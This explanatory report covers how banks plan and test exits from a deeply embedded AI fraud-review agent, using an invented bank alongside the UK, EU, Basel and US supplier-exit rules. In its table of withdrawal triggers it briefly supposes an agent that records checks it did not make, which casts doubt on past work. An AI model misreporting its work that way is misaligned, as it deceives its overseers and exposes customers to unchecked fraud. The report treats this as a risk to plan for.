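# What a credible plan for withdrawing a deeply embedded AI agent requires

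## What does it mean to withdraw an embedded AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. A system that looks up a customer's account, writes a letter, sends it and files the reply is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not. Withdrawing an agent means ending its role in a piece of work, whether the work then passes to another system, passes to people, or stops. This is easy while the agent is a convenience but hard once it is embedded, meaning that its removal would disrupt work the organisation must keep doing. Banks face a similar problem with outsourcing, and their supervisors require them to plan how they would leave a critical supplier. Whether such planning would work for an agent depends on what the organisation would have to undo.

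### A fraud desk without its agent

An imaginary bank uses monitoring software that raises an alert when a payment looks suspicious. Each alert holds the payment until someone has reviewed it. The numbers below are invented, but the setting is fairly ordinary. In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, includes fraud detection among the functions in which banks are embedding AI. techUK, the UK technology trade body, documents live deployments in fraud and financial crime in *Agents of Change* (2026), its report on generative and agentic AI.

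At first the software raised 500 alerts a day, and 42 investigators cleared about 12 each. Then the bank bought an agent from an outside company. The agent opens every alert, pulls the payment history, checks whether the customer's phone or address has recently changed, and texts the customer a question. If the answers fit the bank's rules for a false alarm, it closes the alert. Otherwise it prepares a file and passes it to an investigator. Because reviewing alerts now took less staff time, the bank set its software to flag more payments, and alerts rose to 4,000 a day. The agent now closes 3,400 of them. The other 600 go to the 30 remaining investigators, who can each clear 20 a day because the agent has already prepared the files.

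Suppose the agent is gone tomorrow. The monitoring software still raises 4,000 alerts, but the investigators have no prepared files, so they go back to reviewing 12 each, or 360 in all. By evening 3,640 payments are stuck, a backlog that would take the team ten days to clear even with no new alerts. Customers whose rent has not gone through start to call. The bank also can't compile its weekly fraud figures, because they come from the agent's case notes. The bank could release the held payments without review, but that would let some of the fraud through.

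Most of the standard terms apply to this case. The outside company is the provider. Fraud review, unlike booking meeting rooms, is a critical service because its failure would seriously harm customers, the bank or the wider system. The bank's impact tolerance is the maximum disruption to that service it has decided it can accept, usually stated as a length of time. If the bank has decided that a legitimate payment may wait at most 24 hours, it will breach its tolerance on the second day.

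An exit plan is a documented plan for leaving the provider while the service continues. It sets out who gives notice, who exports the data, what takes over and in which order. If the contract is running out, the bank can run the old agent and a new one side by side for three months. If the provider becomes insolvent, the bank faces a stressed exit, which is one forced at short notice. How well either exit goes depends on the agent's substitutability, which is how easily another provider, another system or the bank itself could replace it. A fraud agent that runs on two years of instructions particular to one bank is much less substitutable than a transcription tool with a dozen near-identical rivals.

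A fallback is how the work gets done while the agent is unavailable. It might be a crude rule that releases every payment under £50 and holds the rest. A fallback in which people do the work without the agent, such as investigators reviewing alerts from scratch, is a manual reversion. An exit plan differs from a fallback because it has to end in an arrangement that can last. The £50 rule may work for a weekend, but no bank could run its fraud controls that way for a year.

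### Four ways a withdrawal can end

The mildest outcome is a temporary pause. The bank switches the agent off for an afternoon, lets alerts queue, and switches it on again. This is acceptable as long as the queue stays within the impact tolerance, so a pause that is harmless for one agent can be serious for another.

Replacement passes the work to another system, which could be another agent or the older software that scores payments by fixed rules. Manual reversion gives the work to people, for a few days or permanently. The last option is to end the activity. A bank can hardly stop looking for fraud, but it can stop doing some of what the agent made possible. In the example, it could set its software back to the old threshold, which would reduce alerts to about 500 a day. The 30 investigators could clear 360 of those, and overtime or borrowed staff might cover the rest, but some payments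 that the bank now checks would go through unexamined.

In practice, one outcome leads to another. A pause that lasts too long becomes a reversion to manual work, which has to continue until a replacement is ready. A plan that names only the final state ("we will move to another provider") does not cover the weeks before the move.

### What forces a withdrawal

Seven kinds of event can lead an organisation to withdraw an agent. They differ most in how much warning they give and whether the agent can keep working while the organisation arranges an alternative.

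| Trigger | Example at the bank | Usual warning | Can the agent work during the handover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The provider's servers go down | None | No, though it normally comes back |
| Provider failure | The provider becomes insolvent or closes the product | Days to months | Perhaps, until the service ends |
| Legal order | A court forbids the agent's use of certain customer data | Depends on the order | Only as far as the order allows |
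| Price or contract dispute | The provider triples its price at renewal | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Poor performance | After a model update, the agent closes more real frauds as false alarms | Gradual, if the bank measures it | Yes, with extra checks |
| Security breach | An attacker steals the agent's login | None | No |
| Suspected misbehaviour | The agent records checks that it did not make | Little or none | No |

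A price dispute is the comfortable case. The bank can test a successor against the agent it already has and switch when the results match. Suspected misbehaviour is probably the worst, because it also casts doubt on work already done. If the agent in the example has been recording false checks for 30 days, the bank has about 100,000 closed alerts that it can no longer rely on, and it needs people to recheck them at the very moment when it is short of people. Nor is a second agent built on the same model an obvious refuge, since it may have the same fault. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, treats this as a live concern: recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of agents that interact. (To align a system is to get it to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend.)

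The same report links AI to deeper interconnection through common technologies and providers. An outage or provider failure may therefore hit many firms on the same day. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from the University of Cambridge, found that 76% of responding financial firms used OpenAI's models. If a provider of that size failed, a bank would be looking for a replacement at the same time as its competitors. This exposure is called concentration risk, whether it affects one organisation or a whole sector.

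### How an agent becomes embedded

The imaginary bank made its agent irremovable without anyone deciding to, through a series of steps that each made sense at the time.

To do its job, the agent first needed an account in the alert system, read access to payment histories, a channel for texting customers and the right to close cases. Engineers built each link, and the security team approved it. A successor will need all of these permissions granted again. Other systems then came to rely on what the agent produced. The case database expects a fraud code that the agent fills in, and the weekly figures draw on that code. These dependencies are riskier than the permissions because the team that built the weekly figures may never have told the fraud desk where it gets its data.

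The agent next accumulated prompts, memory and data. A prompt is the written instruction that steers a model. Whenever the agent mishandled a case, someone on the fraud desk added a line to its prompt, and after two years the prompt amounts to a detailed fraud policy worded to suit one particular model. The agent also has a memory, the notes it keeps from one case to the next. Building agents this way is common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study by Pan and colleagues, drew on 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 70% of the agents in that study relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without adjusting their internal weights. The figure is a year old, and practice changes quickly. Where organisations still build agents this way, much of what they have taught the agents is text. This makes withdrawal easier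 if an organisation has its own copy and harder if the only copy is on the provider's servers.

Organisations also tend to know less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. In a 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems developed in-house. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, also reports that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

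The bank then went from 42 investigators to 30. It could do this without dismissing anyone, by letting some people retire and moving others to the mortgage department. Official figures suggest that outright job cuts are still uncommon. In June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that around half of businesses saw no effect of AI on their headcount. Even among medium-sized firms, where cuts were most frequent, just under 7% reported a decrease. But headcount is a poor measure of embedding, because investigators who now handle mortgages still count as employees even though they no longer work on fraud. The investigators who stay also get less practice at routine alerts, which may matter as much as their number.

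Meanwhile, the bank redesigned its procedures around the agent's speed. This change does the most damage in the example and is the easiest to overlook. Even if the bank could call back all 12 of the investigators it lost, the full team of 42 would clear only 504 of the 4,000 daily alerts. The departures account for 144 alerts of the daily shortfall, and nearly all the rest comes from the decision to flag more payments. A bank that has kept its whole fraud team as a fallback may therefore not realize that the team could handle only a small fraction of the alerts. Promises to customers create the same problem. If the bank now advertises that it resolves held payments within ten minutes, no team of realistic size could keep that promise by hand.

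Last, the bank stopped updating the investigators' manual, which dates from when there were 500 alerts. New kinds of fraud have appeared since then, and the bank has dealt with them by amending only the agent's prompt. A new recruit who follows the manual will be doing an outdated version of the job. The agent's case notes show what it did with each alert, but perhaps only the person who wrote that line of the prompt knows why the bank wanted it done that way.

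A good contract can secure the data and give the bank time to rebuild its connections, but the bank itself has to bring back investigators, reduce the number of alerts and rewrite the manual.

### How much operational work agents do

The survey by the two UK regulators appeared on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

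That headline overstates how much agents do on their own. Most of the deployments support human decisions. About 46% of firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, as the imaginary fraud agent does, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The 46% figure matters more for withdrawal, though withdrawing an advisory agent can also disrupt work. In the example, losing the prepared files alone cuts the team's output from 600 alerts a day to 360.

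Garvey and colleagues' worldwide survey, published in April 2026, found that a smaller share of financial firms, 52%, were adopting agentic AI, with 29% at the pilot stage and 23% beyond it. The samples differ, and the respondents very likely had different ideas of what an agent is. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating claims of adoption sceptically because there is no clear definition. The Financial Stability Board describes agents as systems that plan and carry out complex goals independently, and many decision-support tools would not fit that description.

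Finance is also well ahead of most of the economy. ONS found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI of any kind in June 2026, and only 10% of those used it extensively. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses Census Bureau data from November 2025 to January 2026 and estimates that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function.

These figures count firms that use the technology, so a firm trialling one coding assistant counts as much as one that has rebuilt its fraud desk around AI. Exposure is very uneven. Wraight reports that almost half of the firms in the UK survey had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all systems reported. Outside providers supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most material, up from 35% in 2024. Critical third-party dependencies were already a high or severe concern for 40% of firms,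 and 63% expected them to be within one to three years.

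## What must a bank's plan for leaving a critical supplier contain?

A bank that hands work to an outside supplier stays responsible for that work, even if the supplier goes out of business. Supervisors therefore want the bank to plan its exit while relations are still good, preferably before it signs the contract. The fullest description of such a plan is in chapter 10 of *SS2/21*, a statement on outsourcing and other third-party risk from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and it expected them to comply by 31 March 2022. The EU has put similar demands into law, while international and US supervisors have issued guidance.

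### How exit planning became a duty

In 2005 the Joint Forum, an international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, published *Outsourcing in financial services*. Outsourcing meant paying another company for work that a bank would otherwise do itself. As finance became more digital, banks also came to depend on suppliers for services they had never performed, and the concept of outsourcing no longer covered all the risks. In 2025 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced the 2005 paper for banks with its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk*. The principles cover any formal arrangement under which a third party provides a bank with a service.

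EU legislators were also worried about bargaining power. In the preamble to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) reproduces unofficially, they wrote that financial firms often struggled to negotiate terms that fitted their regulatory duties. Even when a contract gave firms rights, such as the right to audit the supplier, these could be hard to enforce. Suppliers sold much the same service to every kind of customer and had little reason to adapt it for a bank. Existing EU guidelines on outsourcing also did too little about the risk of the whole sector depending on a few critical technology providers. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022).

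The PRA also wanted to help firms safely adopt the cloud (computing power and software rented from a provider's data centres) and other new technology. Many of its examples involve the cloud.

### Continuity first, exit as a last resort

The PRA expects a firm to develop, maintain and test a business continuity plan and a documented exit strategy for each material outsourcing arrangement. An arrangement is material if problems with it could threaten the firm's safety and soundness, including its ability to keep important services running. The imaginary bank's fraud agent would almost certainly count as material outsourcing. Its provider does work every day that the bank would otherwise do itself. Buying an off-the-shelf machine-learning model falls outside the PRA's definition of outsourcing, but if the purchase is equally material, the firm must still apply equally robust controls.

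The continuity plan covers disruption the firm can get through without leaving the supplier. For a cloud service, the firm might spread the work over several data centres, keep a back-up vendor, or retain the ability to run the service on its own machines. The PRA does not rank these options. It wants the firm and the supplier each to have a plan that can cope with "severe but plausible" disruption.

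The exit strategy must cover planned exits, which a firm makes for commercial, performance or strategic reasons, separately from stressed exits. The PRA focuses mostly on stressed exits, which it treats as a last resort for disruption that other continuity measures cannot manage. The fraud desk, for example, could rely on its fallbacks during a morning's outage but would need a stressed exit if the provider went into liquidation.

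### The regulator judges the result

The PRA wants customers to keep receiving important services within a firm's impact tolerance when the firm leaves a failing supplier. It does not prescribe or prefer a method. For the imaginary bank, this means legitimate payments must still go through within 24 hours. A plan built on overtime, borrowed staff and fewer alerts could satisfy the regulator, provided the bank still kept fraud under control. Even a well-designed move to a new agent would not satisfy it if payments were stuck for three weeks.

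The bank must identify exits that would work and seriously consider those that best protect its services. The obvious options are to bring the work in-house or transfer it to another provider, but the PRA accepts any viable method.

To bring the work in-house, the fraud desk could hire about 300 more investigators to review every alert by hand, or cut alerts back to their old level and hire about 12. Either might be acceptable, but a plan that lists only "return to manual review" leaves it unclear which option the bank has chosen.

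A transfer needs a provider that can take on the work in time. The PRA suggests that banks look at new suppliers as they appear, tools for moving data and applications, and industry codes and standards. It notes that these tools keep evolving, so a bank that found no practical alternative two years ago may have one now.

### Ways to buy time

Neither exit is likely to be ready on the day the provider fails, so the PRA asks firms to consider temporary measures, even ones that would make poor long-term solutions. One such measure is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the supplier's software and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, typically the supplier's insolvency. In joint guidance (Federal Register, 2023), the three US federal banking agencies also suggest that a bank consider escrow when buying software.

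Escrow gives the bank a copy of the software, but not the people who know how to run it or the computers it runs on. A bank that bought an agent because it had no AI engineers would have to find some before it could use the copy. The copy also has to be current. If the supplier last updated it a year ago, it may no longer match the system the bank's staff have been using.

A step-in right lets the customer take over a service when the supplier is failing to deliver it. This works best if the supplier has a team and systems dedicated to that customer. If forty banks share one platform, none of them can easily take control of it. When the PRA reviewed insurers' contingency plans in 2019, it counted awareness of this difficulty as good practice. It also counted contract terms that would move the supplier's employees to the insurer or give the insurer access to the supplier's data and systems.

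In the EU, Article 30(3)(f) of DORA also requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period. During this period, the supplier continues to provide the service while the customer moves to another supplier or builds its own solution. The period must be "adequate" and consistent with the complexity of the service, but the law doesn't set a number of days.

A transition period suits a price dispute or a planned change of supplier, but it helps much less if the supplier can't pay its staff. DORA partly addresses this by requiring firms to consider, before they sign, which insolvency law would apply and what might stop them from recovering their data urgently. A bank that leaves because it no longer trusts the service may want the supplier to stop immediately.

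### What the bank settles before it signs

The PRA expects a firm to start both plans as soon as it has judged a proposed arrangement to be material, before there is a contract. The firm is already vetting suppliers at that stage, so it can note which of the others might serve as a replacement. It should estimate the cost, staffing and timing of both a planned and a stressed exit and include those estimates in its risk assessment. The firm can then see before it signs whether leaving would cost more than the service saves.

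The bank also identifies the data it would need to access, recover or transfer first. For the fraud desk, this would be the open alerts, the recent case notes and the current version of the agent's prompt. The provider might hold all three, but the bank can make their return a condition of the deal before it signs.

The other supervisors also want firms to consider exit before they sign a contract. Article 29 of DORA requires firms to assess whether a prospective supplier is "not easily substitutable" and to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. The Basel Committee treats the cost, timing and contractual limits of an exit as part of due diligence. For US agencies, the first stage of planning includes contingency plans for moving an activity elsewhere or bringing it in-house.

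A plan also needs triggers for leaving. The PRA asks firms to define performance and risk indicators that may prompt an exit if breached. The fraud desk might set one for the share of closed alerts that later prove to be real frauds, and another for how many months of cash the provider has left. A bank can nearly always find a reason to give a struggling supplier one more month, and a threshold it set before the trouble began makes the delay harder to justify. Under the Basel principles, the conditions for leaving belong in a strategy that the board of directors approves.

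The firm then has to work out what a stressed exit would involve, including the assets and skills it would need. The imaginary bank would need people who can review an alert from scratch and reconnect the case database. It might have enough investigators to review the alerts but nobody who can reconnect the database. The PRA wants firms to test the stressed plan as soon as practically possible to see whether it works and meets their expectations on cost and impact tolerance.

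### Who acts, and how they know it worked

The PRA wants clear roles for everyone involved in an exit. A larger firm might set up a team from the business, control functions and IT, chaired by a senior manager. Someone must be responsible for approving the plan and its updates, and someone must have the authority to activate it. Firms can easily neglect to assign that authority. If the head of the fraud desk believes that only the chief executive can end the contract, and the chief executive is waiting for the fraud desk's advice, the bank can lose a day before anyone activates the plan.

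Firms also have to define a successful exit in measurable terms, such as cost, functionality, time and impact tolerance. For example, the fraud desk could allow two days to get back to clearing every legitimate payment in under 24 hours, two weeks to restore the weekly fraud figures, and six months to have a lasting replacement. These targets help the bank judge whether an exit is going badly or is merely unpleasant.

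Plans go out of date, so the PRA expects firms to review them periodically and consider anything that might make an exit easier or harder, such as a new competitor to the supplier or a change in the firm's own requirements. If the imaginary bank had written its plan before it let its alerts multiply, the contact details might still be right, but the staffing estimate would be wrong by a factor of eight.

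### What EU law adds

The DORA provisions concern information and communication technology (ICT) services, a category broad enough to take in most software that a bank obtains from a supplier on a continuing basis. They start with the right to leave. Under Article 28(7), firms must ensure that they can terminate any ICT contract in four situations:

- The supplier significantly breaches the law, regulations or the contract.
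- Monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the supplier performs, including material changes to the arrangement or to the supplier's own situation.
- There is evidence of weakness in how the supplier manages ICT risk, particularly in how it protects data.
- The arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively.

An agent that began closing real fraud cases after a model update would plausibly fall under the second of these. A higher price at renewal is not on the list, so the bank would have to rely on the ordinary notice clause it negotiated.

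The PRA's examples of reasons to consider terminating a contract also include a subcontractor's insolvency and an incident at a subcontractor that pushes the firm outside its impact tolerances. The company that sold the imaginary bank its agent may well rent the underlying model from an AI developer, so the bank could end up planning an exit because of a company it has no contract with.

Article 28(8) requires firms to have an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must take account of the supplier's possible failure, a decline in quality and disruption from a failed service. Firms must identify alternatives and prepare transition plans for moving the service and the data, securely and completely, to another provider or back in-house. The plans must be comprehensive, documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed.

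DORA sets a stricter standard for exits than the UK does, at least on paper. Firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business activities, limiting their compliance with regulation or harming the continuity and quality of client services. The UK's PRA allows disruption up to the impact tolerance. Few banks could lose a deeply embedded supplier overnight without any disruption, so supervisors presumably interpret DORA's requirement in light of its general principle of proportionality.

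*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which supplements DORA, sets more detailed requirements. Under Article 10, a firm's policy must require a separate, documented exit plan for each contract that supports a critical or important function. Each plan must consider persistent interruptions, failed delivery and the unexpected end of the contract, and must be "realistic, feasible, based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions".

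Article 10 also requires an implementation schedule that fits the exit and termination terms in the contract. If the fraud desk needs nine months to replace its agent but the provider can leave on three months' notice, the desk could be without an agent for six months. The lawyers who negotiated the notice period and the managers who estimated the migration may never have compared the two numbers, even if both groups worked carefully.

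Article 30(2)(d) of DORA requires every ICT contract to provide for the recovery and return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or ceases business, or if the contract is terminated. For the fraud agent, this should cover the payment histories and customer details that it processed. Coverage of the agent's memory and the accumulated text of its prompt could depend on the contract's wording, so a bank that wants them back would be wise to name them in the contract.

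### How the Basel principles and US guidance handle the ending

The Basel Committee's terms differ slightly from the PRA's. It asks banks for "exit plans" for planned terminations and "exit strategies" for unplanned ones, both in proportion to how critical and how substitutable the service is. It says banks should update and test their exit plans to see whether the budget, staff, infrastructure, knowledge and access to data would be available.

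Its list of practical matters is useful because it includes the work that follows a departure. The bank has to preserve audit trails, archive or destroy sensitive data and revoke access to its systems. The withdrawal is incomplete if the fraud agent's provider still has a working login to the alert system after the contract ends. For critical services, plans should also cover the transfer of applications, models, intellectual property, equipment and people.

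Unplanned exits cost money that nobody has budgeted, so the committee expects banks to have a process for approving extra spending and for finding outside expertise, such as consultants and temporary workers. A bank that needs 20 temporary investigators within days, for example, will not want to wait for its annual budget round. The committee also wants an up-to-date list of the people in the emergency group.

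US agencies' 2023 guidance lists factors for banks to consider, including alternative suppliers, the time and resources a transition needs, termination fees, the handling of data and system connections, and the effects on customers. It also covers jointly owned intellectual property, which the imaginary bank could easily have overlooked. The bank's staff wrote the fraud policy into the agent's prompt, but the provider's engineers may have helped to word it.

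The agencies suggest contract terms that give reasonable notice, require the bank's data to be promptly returned or destroyed, and settle who pays for the transition. If the supplier goes bankrupt or its business fails, the bank should ideally be able to move its accounts, data or activities to another supplier without penalty. If a supplier refuses such terms, the agencies advise a bank with little negotiating power to understand the remaining risks and decide whether it can accept them. If it can't, it should look for another supplier, do the work itself or negotiate alongside other banks. EU legislators made many such terms compulsory, so a bank can at least tell the supplier that the law requires them.

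Both the Basel and US texts also include the option of discontinuing an activity. The PRA and DORA focus on keeping the service going, which makes sense for fraud review, but stopping may be the better plan for some activities that an agent has made possible.

The US position may soon change. The 2023 guidance replaced separate documents from each of the three agencies (National Law Review, *FDIC, FRB and OCC Issue Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, 2023). In May 2026, four industry groups proposed reforms to third-party risk management (ICBA, *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms*, 2026). On 11 September, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued proposed guidance on third-party risk for comment (OCC, *2026 bulletins*, 2026).

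### Where the four regimes agree and differ

Under all four, a bank should think about leaving before it signs, prepare for the supplier's sudden failure, and consider both another supplier and its own staff as replacements. The four differ more in legal force and in how much they leave the bank to decide.

| | UK | EU | Basel | US (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Regulator's expectations on how to comply with binding rules | Binding law | International guidance for banks and supervisors | Guidance that informs bank examinations |
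| Where exit planning applies | Each material outsourcing arrangement | Each ICT contract supporting a critical or important function | All third-party arrangements, in more depth for critical services | All third-party relationships, according to risk |
| Sudden exit | Main focus of the plan | Compulsory scenario | Separate exit strategy | Contingency planning and contract terms |
| Test of success | Important services stay within impact tolerances | No disruption, loss of compliance or harm to client services | Safe and sound termination | Efficient termination, with legal and customer effects under control |
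| Transition period | A temporary measure to consider | Compulsory in contracts for critical services | A matter for the plan to consider | Reasonable time for an orderly transition |
| Testing of exit plans | Expected, as far as possible | Compulsory | Expected | No specific exit test |

The PRA's statement is not itself a rule, but it explains how the regulator expects firms to comply with binding rules, so a bank would need a good reason to ignore it. US banks have a practical reason to follow their regulators' guidance, because examiners can take their findings into account in a bank's supervisory rating and the agencies can act against unsafe or unsound practices. The Basel principles reach banks mainly through national supervisors, who decide how to apply them.

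### How much planning is enough

A small building society's exit plan can be simpler than a global bank's. All four regimes apply proportionality in some form, adjusting the work required to the firm's size and complexity and the importance of the service. The PRA uses "proportionality" when discussing the firm's characteristics and "materiality" for the potential impact of a particular arrangement. Both can change, so firms should reassess them.

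The PRA gives the example of a bank that wants to move its core banking platform (the system that holds accounts and records transactions) to the cloud. If the firm is significant, the PRA may expect it to choose one or more of the most resilient options available. A smaller firm could choose a less resilient but still robust option. Firms in a group may also rely on the group's exit plans if those plans adequately protect their own services.

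The European Commission lists considerations that can make a firm's policy more or less demanding, including how easily the firm could transfer the service and whether it depends on only a few suppliers. A small bank can therefore still face a demanding task if a hard-to-replace supplier runs something vital. The Basel Committee says that proportionality does not exempt an arrangement from appropriate risk management. At the imaginary bank, the fraud agent needs a proper plan however small the bank is, while half a page might be enough for an agent that books meeting rooms.

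The rules also recognise that some suppliers have no ready replacement. The PRA acknowledges that the UK branches of overseas banks may have few ways to leave a supplier that belongs to their own group, but it still expects them to take reasonable steps to find some. Where no alternative supplier exists for a critical service, the Basel principles call for a continuity plan for keeping the service going. For the fraud desk, that would mean deciding in advance which payments its 30 investigators should review first and which the bank would let through unchecked.

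## How is it tested whether a supplier can be replaced?

An exit plan rests on estimates, such as how long a new provider would need and how many people the bank would have to hire. Banks in the EU must record some of these estimates in a register that supervisors collect. Checking them requires testing, and tests vary widely in what they can show. In 2018 the British bank TSB left its main IT supplier after years of preparation, including a lot of testing, and still locked many customers out of their accounts.

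### What a bank records in the register

DORA requires financial firms to list their contracts for technology services in a register of information. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956, which the EU's law database EUR-Lex publishes, sets out the form. For services that support a critical or important function, one page of it deals with how hard the supplier would be to replace. Most of the answers come from fixed lists. If the imaginary bank were in the EU, its entry for the fraud agent might look like this:

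| Field | Answers the form allows | The bank's answer | The bank's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutability of the provider | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily substitutable | Highly complex | Rival agents exist, but the prompt suits one particular model |
| Why it is hard to replace | No real alternatives; difficult migration; both | Difficult migration | Someone would have to rewrite two years of instructions |
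| Exit plan exists | Yes; no | Yes | The bank has a plan on file |
| Return in-house | Easy; difficult; highly complex | Highly complex | The bank would need about 300 more investigators or far fewer alerts |
| Impact of discontinuing the service | Low; medium; high; not assessed | High | 3,640 payments would be stuck by the first evening |
| Alternative providers identified | Yes; no; not assessed | Yes | One rival has offered a trial |
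| Name of the alternative | Free text, optional | Left blank | The form does not insist |

These answers are less reliable than they look. Firms define the options themselves on a separate sheet, so "difficult" might mean three months at one bank and two years at another. The form has no field for whether anyone has tested the exit plan, so a plan that nobody has opened since the contract began gets the same "yes" as one the bank rehearsed last month. The form does require the date of the bank's last audit of the service, which a bank must enter as 31 December 9999 if it has never done one.

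### What good contingency plans worked out

A one-word answer to whether a supplier can be replaced needs figures to support it. In 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed how insurers would cope if an outside company that administered their policies failed. In the plans it praised, insurers assessed how easily the service could be replaced, which other providers were available, how much money and how many people each option would require, and how long it would take. An insurer that planned to take the work back would also consider whether it needed more staff, where they would be based and whether it had the infrastructure to support them.

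The PRA also considered it good practice for insurers to show that they had tested their key assumptions. This takes much less work than testing a whole exit. If the fraud desk's plan assumes that a rival can start within ten weeks, the bank can ask the rival's last few customers how long it took them. If the plan assumes 12 new investigators within a month, the personnel department can look up how long it took to hire the last 12. An afternoon of such checks might show that the option of hiring 300 is unrealistic.

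In other, more routine examples of good practice, insurers considered the supplier's operational failure as well as its insolvency, had someone suitably senior approve the plan, and named the people who would carry it out. The PRA did not publish how many insurers did any of this, so the review is more useful for deciding what a plan should contain than for judging how common these practices are.

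### From reading the plan to switching supplier

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a legally non-binding guide to cloud outsourcing in July 2025. The ECB (2025) recommends, at a minimum, an in-depth desktop review, in which staff with enough technical expertise go through the bank's exit plan on paper. They should consider how much data the bank would have to move and how complex the applications are, because time estimates that ignore these factors are unreliable. Someone who did not draft the plan should also check that it is feasible.

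At the fraud desk, a careful reader would notice the outdated staffing estimate but probably not discover that the provider exports its case notes in a format no other system can open.

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan talk through an emergency together. For example, they might be told on a Monday that the fraud agent's provider has collapsed and the service will end on Friday, and have to work out who calls whom. The exercise takes little effort and can reveal problems such as the departure of the only engineer who understood the case database. The ECB recommends a similar walkthrough of the tasks to check that the available staff can perform them. However, any durations people give are still guesses, because they are describing the work rather than doing it.

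In a data-restoration test, the bank loads the open alerts, the case notes and the agent's prompt into a system that the provider does not control, and checks that nothing is missing or garbled. The PRA similarly suggests that firms with back-up copies outside the cloud can compare the two sets of data and reconcile any differences. A successful restoration shows that the bank could recover its records, but not that anyone could use them to clear an alert.

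Parallel running tests the replacement itself. For a month, say, the old agent and a new one both receive all 4,000 daily alerts, but only the old agent's decisions take effect. If the two disagree on 200 alerts a day, investigators can judge which agent was right on each. This method can't fully test a system that acts on the world. The fraud agent texts customers, and the bank can't let both agents text the same person about the same payment, so the new agent's conversations go untested. Parallel running also needs the old agent to be working, so it can't be used once the provider has shut down.

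The strongest test is a live switch. The bank turns the old agent off and lets the replacement handle real payments, perhaps starting with a tenth of the alerts and later taking all of them for a day. The bank can learn only from a live switch whether the weekly fraud figures still compile, whether the new agent can handle the Monday peak, and how customers react. However, a switch scheduled for a quiet Tuesday, with engineers from both providers on call, is much easier than a stressed exit. The test can also cause the disruption it is meant to prevent, so the bank needs a quick way back to the old agent. The PRA expects firms to manage any risks that the testing creates.

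The ECB's approach is to review the whole plan and periodically test the most critical steps of the migration. This is a sensible compromise because a full switch is expensive and risky. For the fraud desk, the critical steps might be exporting the prompt and reconnecting the case database.

### Why a disaster-recovery test is not an exit test

Banks in the EU must test their recovery from IT disasters at least once a year, including switches between their main systems and back-up capacity. The ECB advises banks to test for the loss of a component, a whole site and an entire region. A bank that passes every year may believe it is also prepared to lose a supplier.

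If the fraud agent's provider loses its Dublin data centre in a test and has the agent running again from Frankfurt within an hour, the test shows that the service can survive the loss of a building. But the bank still depends on the same company's software, staff and contract, and if that company becomes insolvent, both sites shut down. The ECB points out that a cloud provider is technically able to cut off any customer at any time, leaving neither the customer nor another provider able to resume the service. Spare data centres don't protect the bank from this if they all belong to the same provider.

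The time horizon differs as well. A disaster-recovery test ends when the original service is back, whereas after an exit it never comes back.

### What supervisors have found

The best public figures on whether suppliers can be replaced come from outsourcing registers that the ECB has collected every year since 2022. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) covered 109 large banks, which had 10,427 contracts with external providers for critical functions at the end of 2022. The banks judged that 5% of these contracts would be impossible to substitute and 20% impossible to bring back in-house. About half of the contracts supported time-critical operations.

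The ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) reports that at the end of 2023, banks rated 73.7% of critical external contracts as difficult to substitute and 8.6% as impossible. These percentages appear to be shares of spending rather than of the number of contracts, which would explain why the same publication gives 12.5% as impossible for the end of 2022, while the earlier count of contracts gave 5%. If so, the contracts that banks cannot replace cost considerably more than average.

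Banks could not easily have brought the work in-house either. Of the contracts they rated difficult or impossible to substitute, they rated about 95% as difficult or impossible to bring in-house. They rated roughly a third of the contracts that were impossible to substitute as impossible to bring in-house too. If the ECB weighted all these figures in the same way, about 3% of this spending went on services that banks believed they could neither substitute nor bring in-house.

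The share rated impossible fell between the two years, from 12.5% to 8.6%, but the share rated easy also fell, from 20.3% to 17.7%. Banks may have found alternatives for some suppliers, or they may have changed what they count as impossible.

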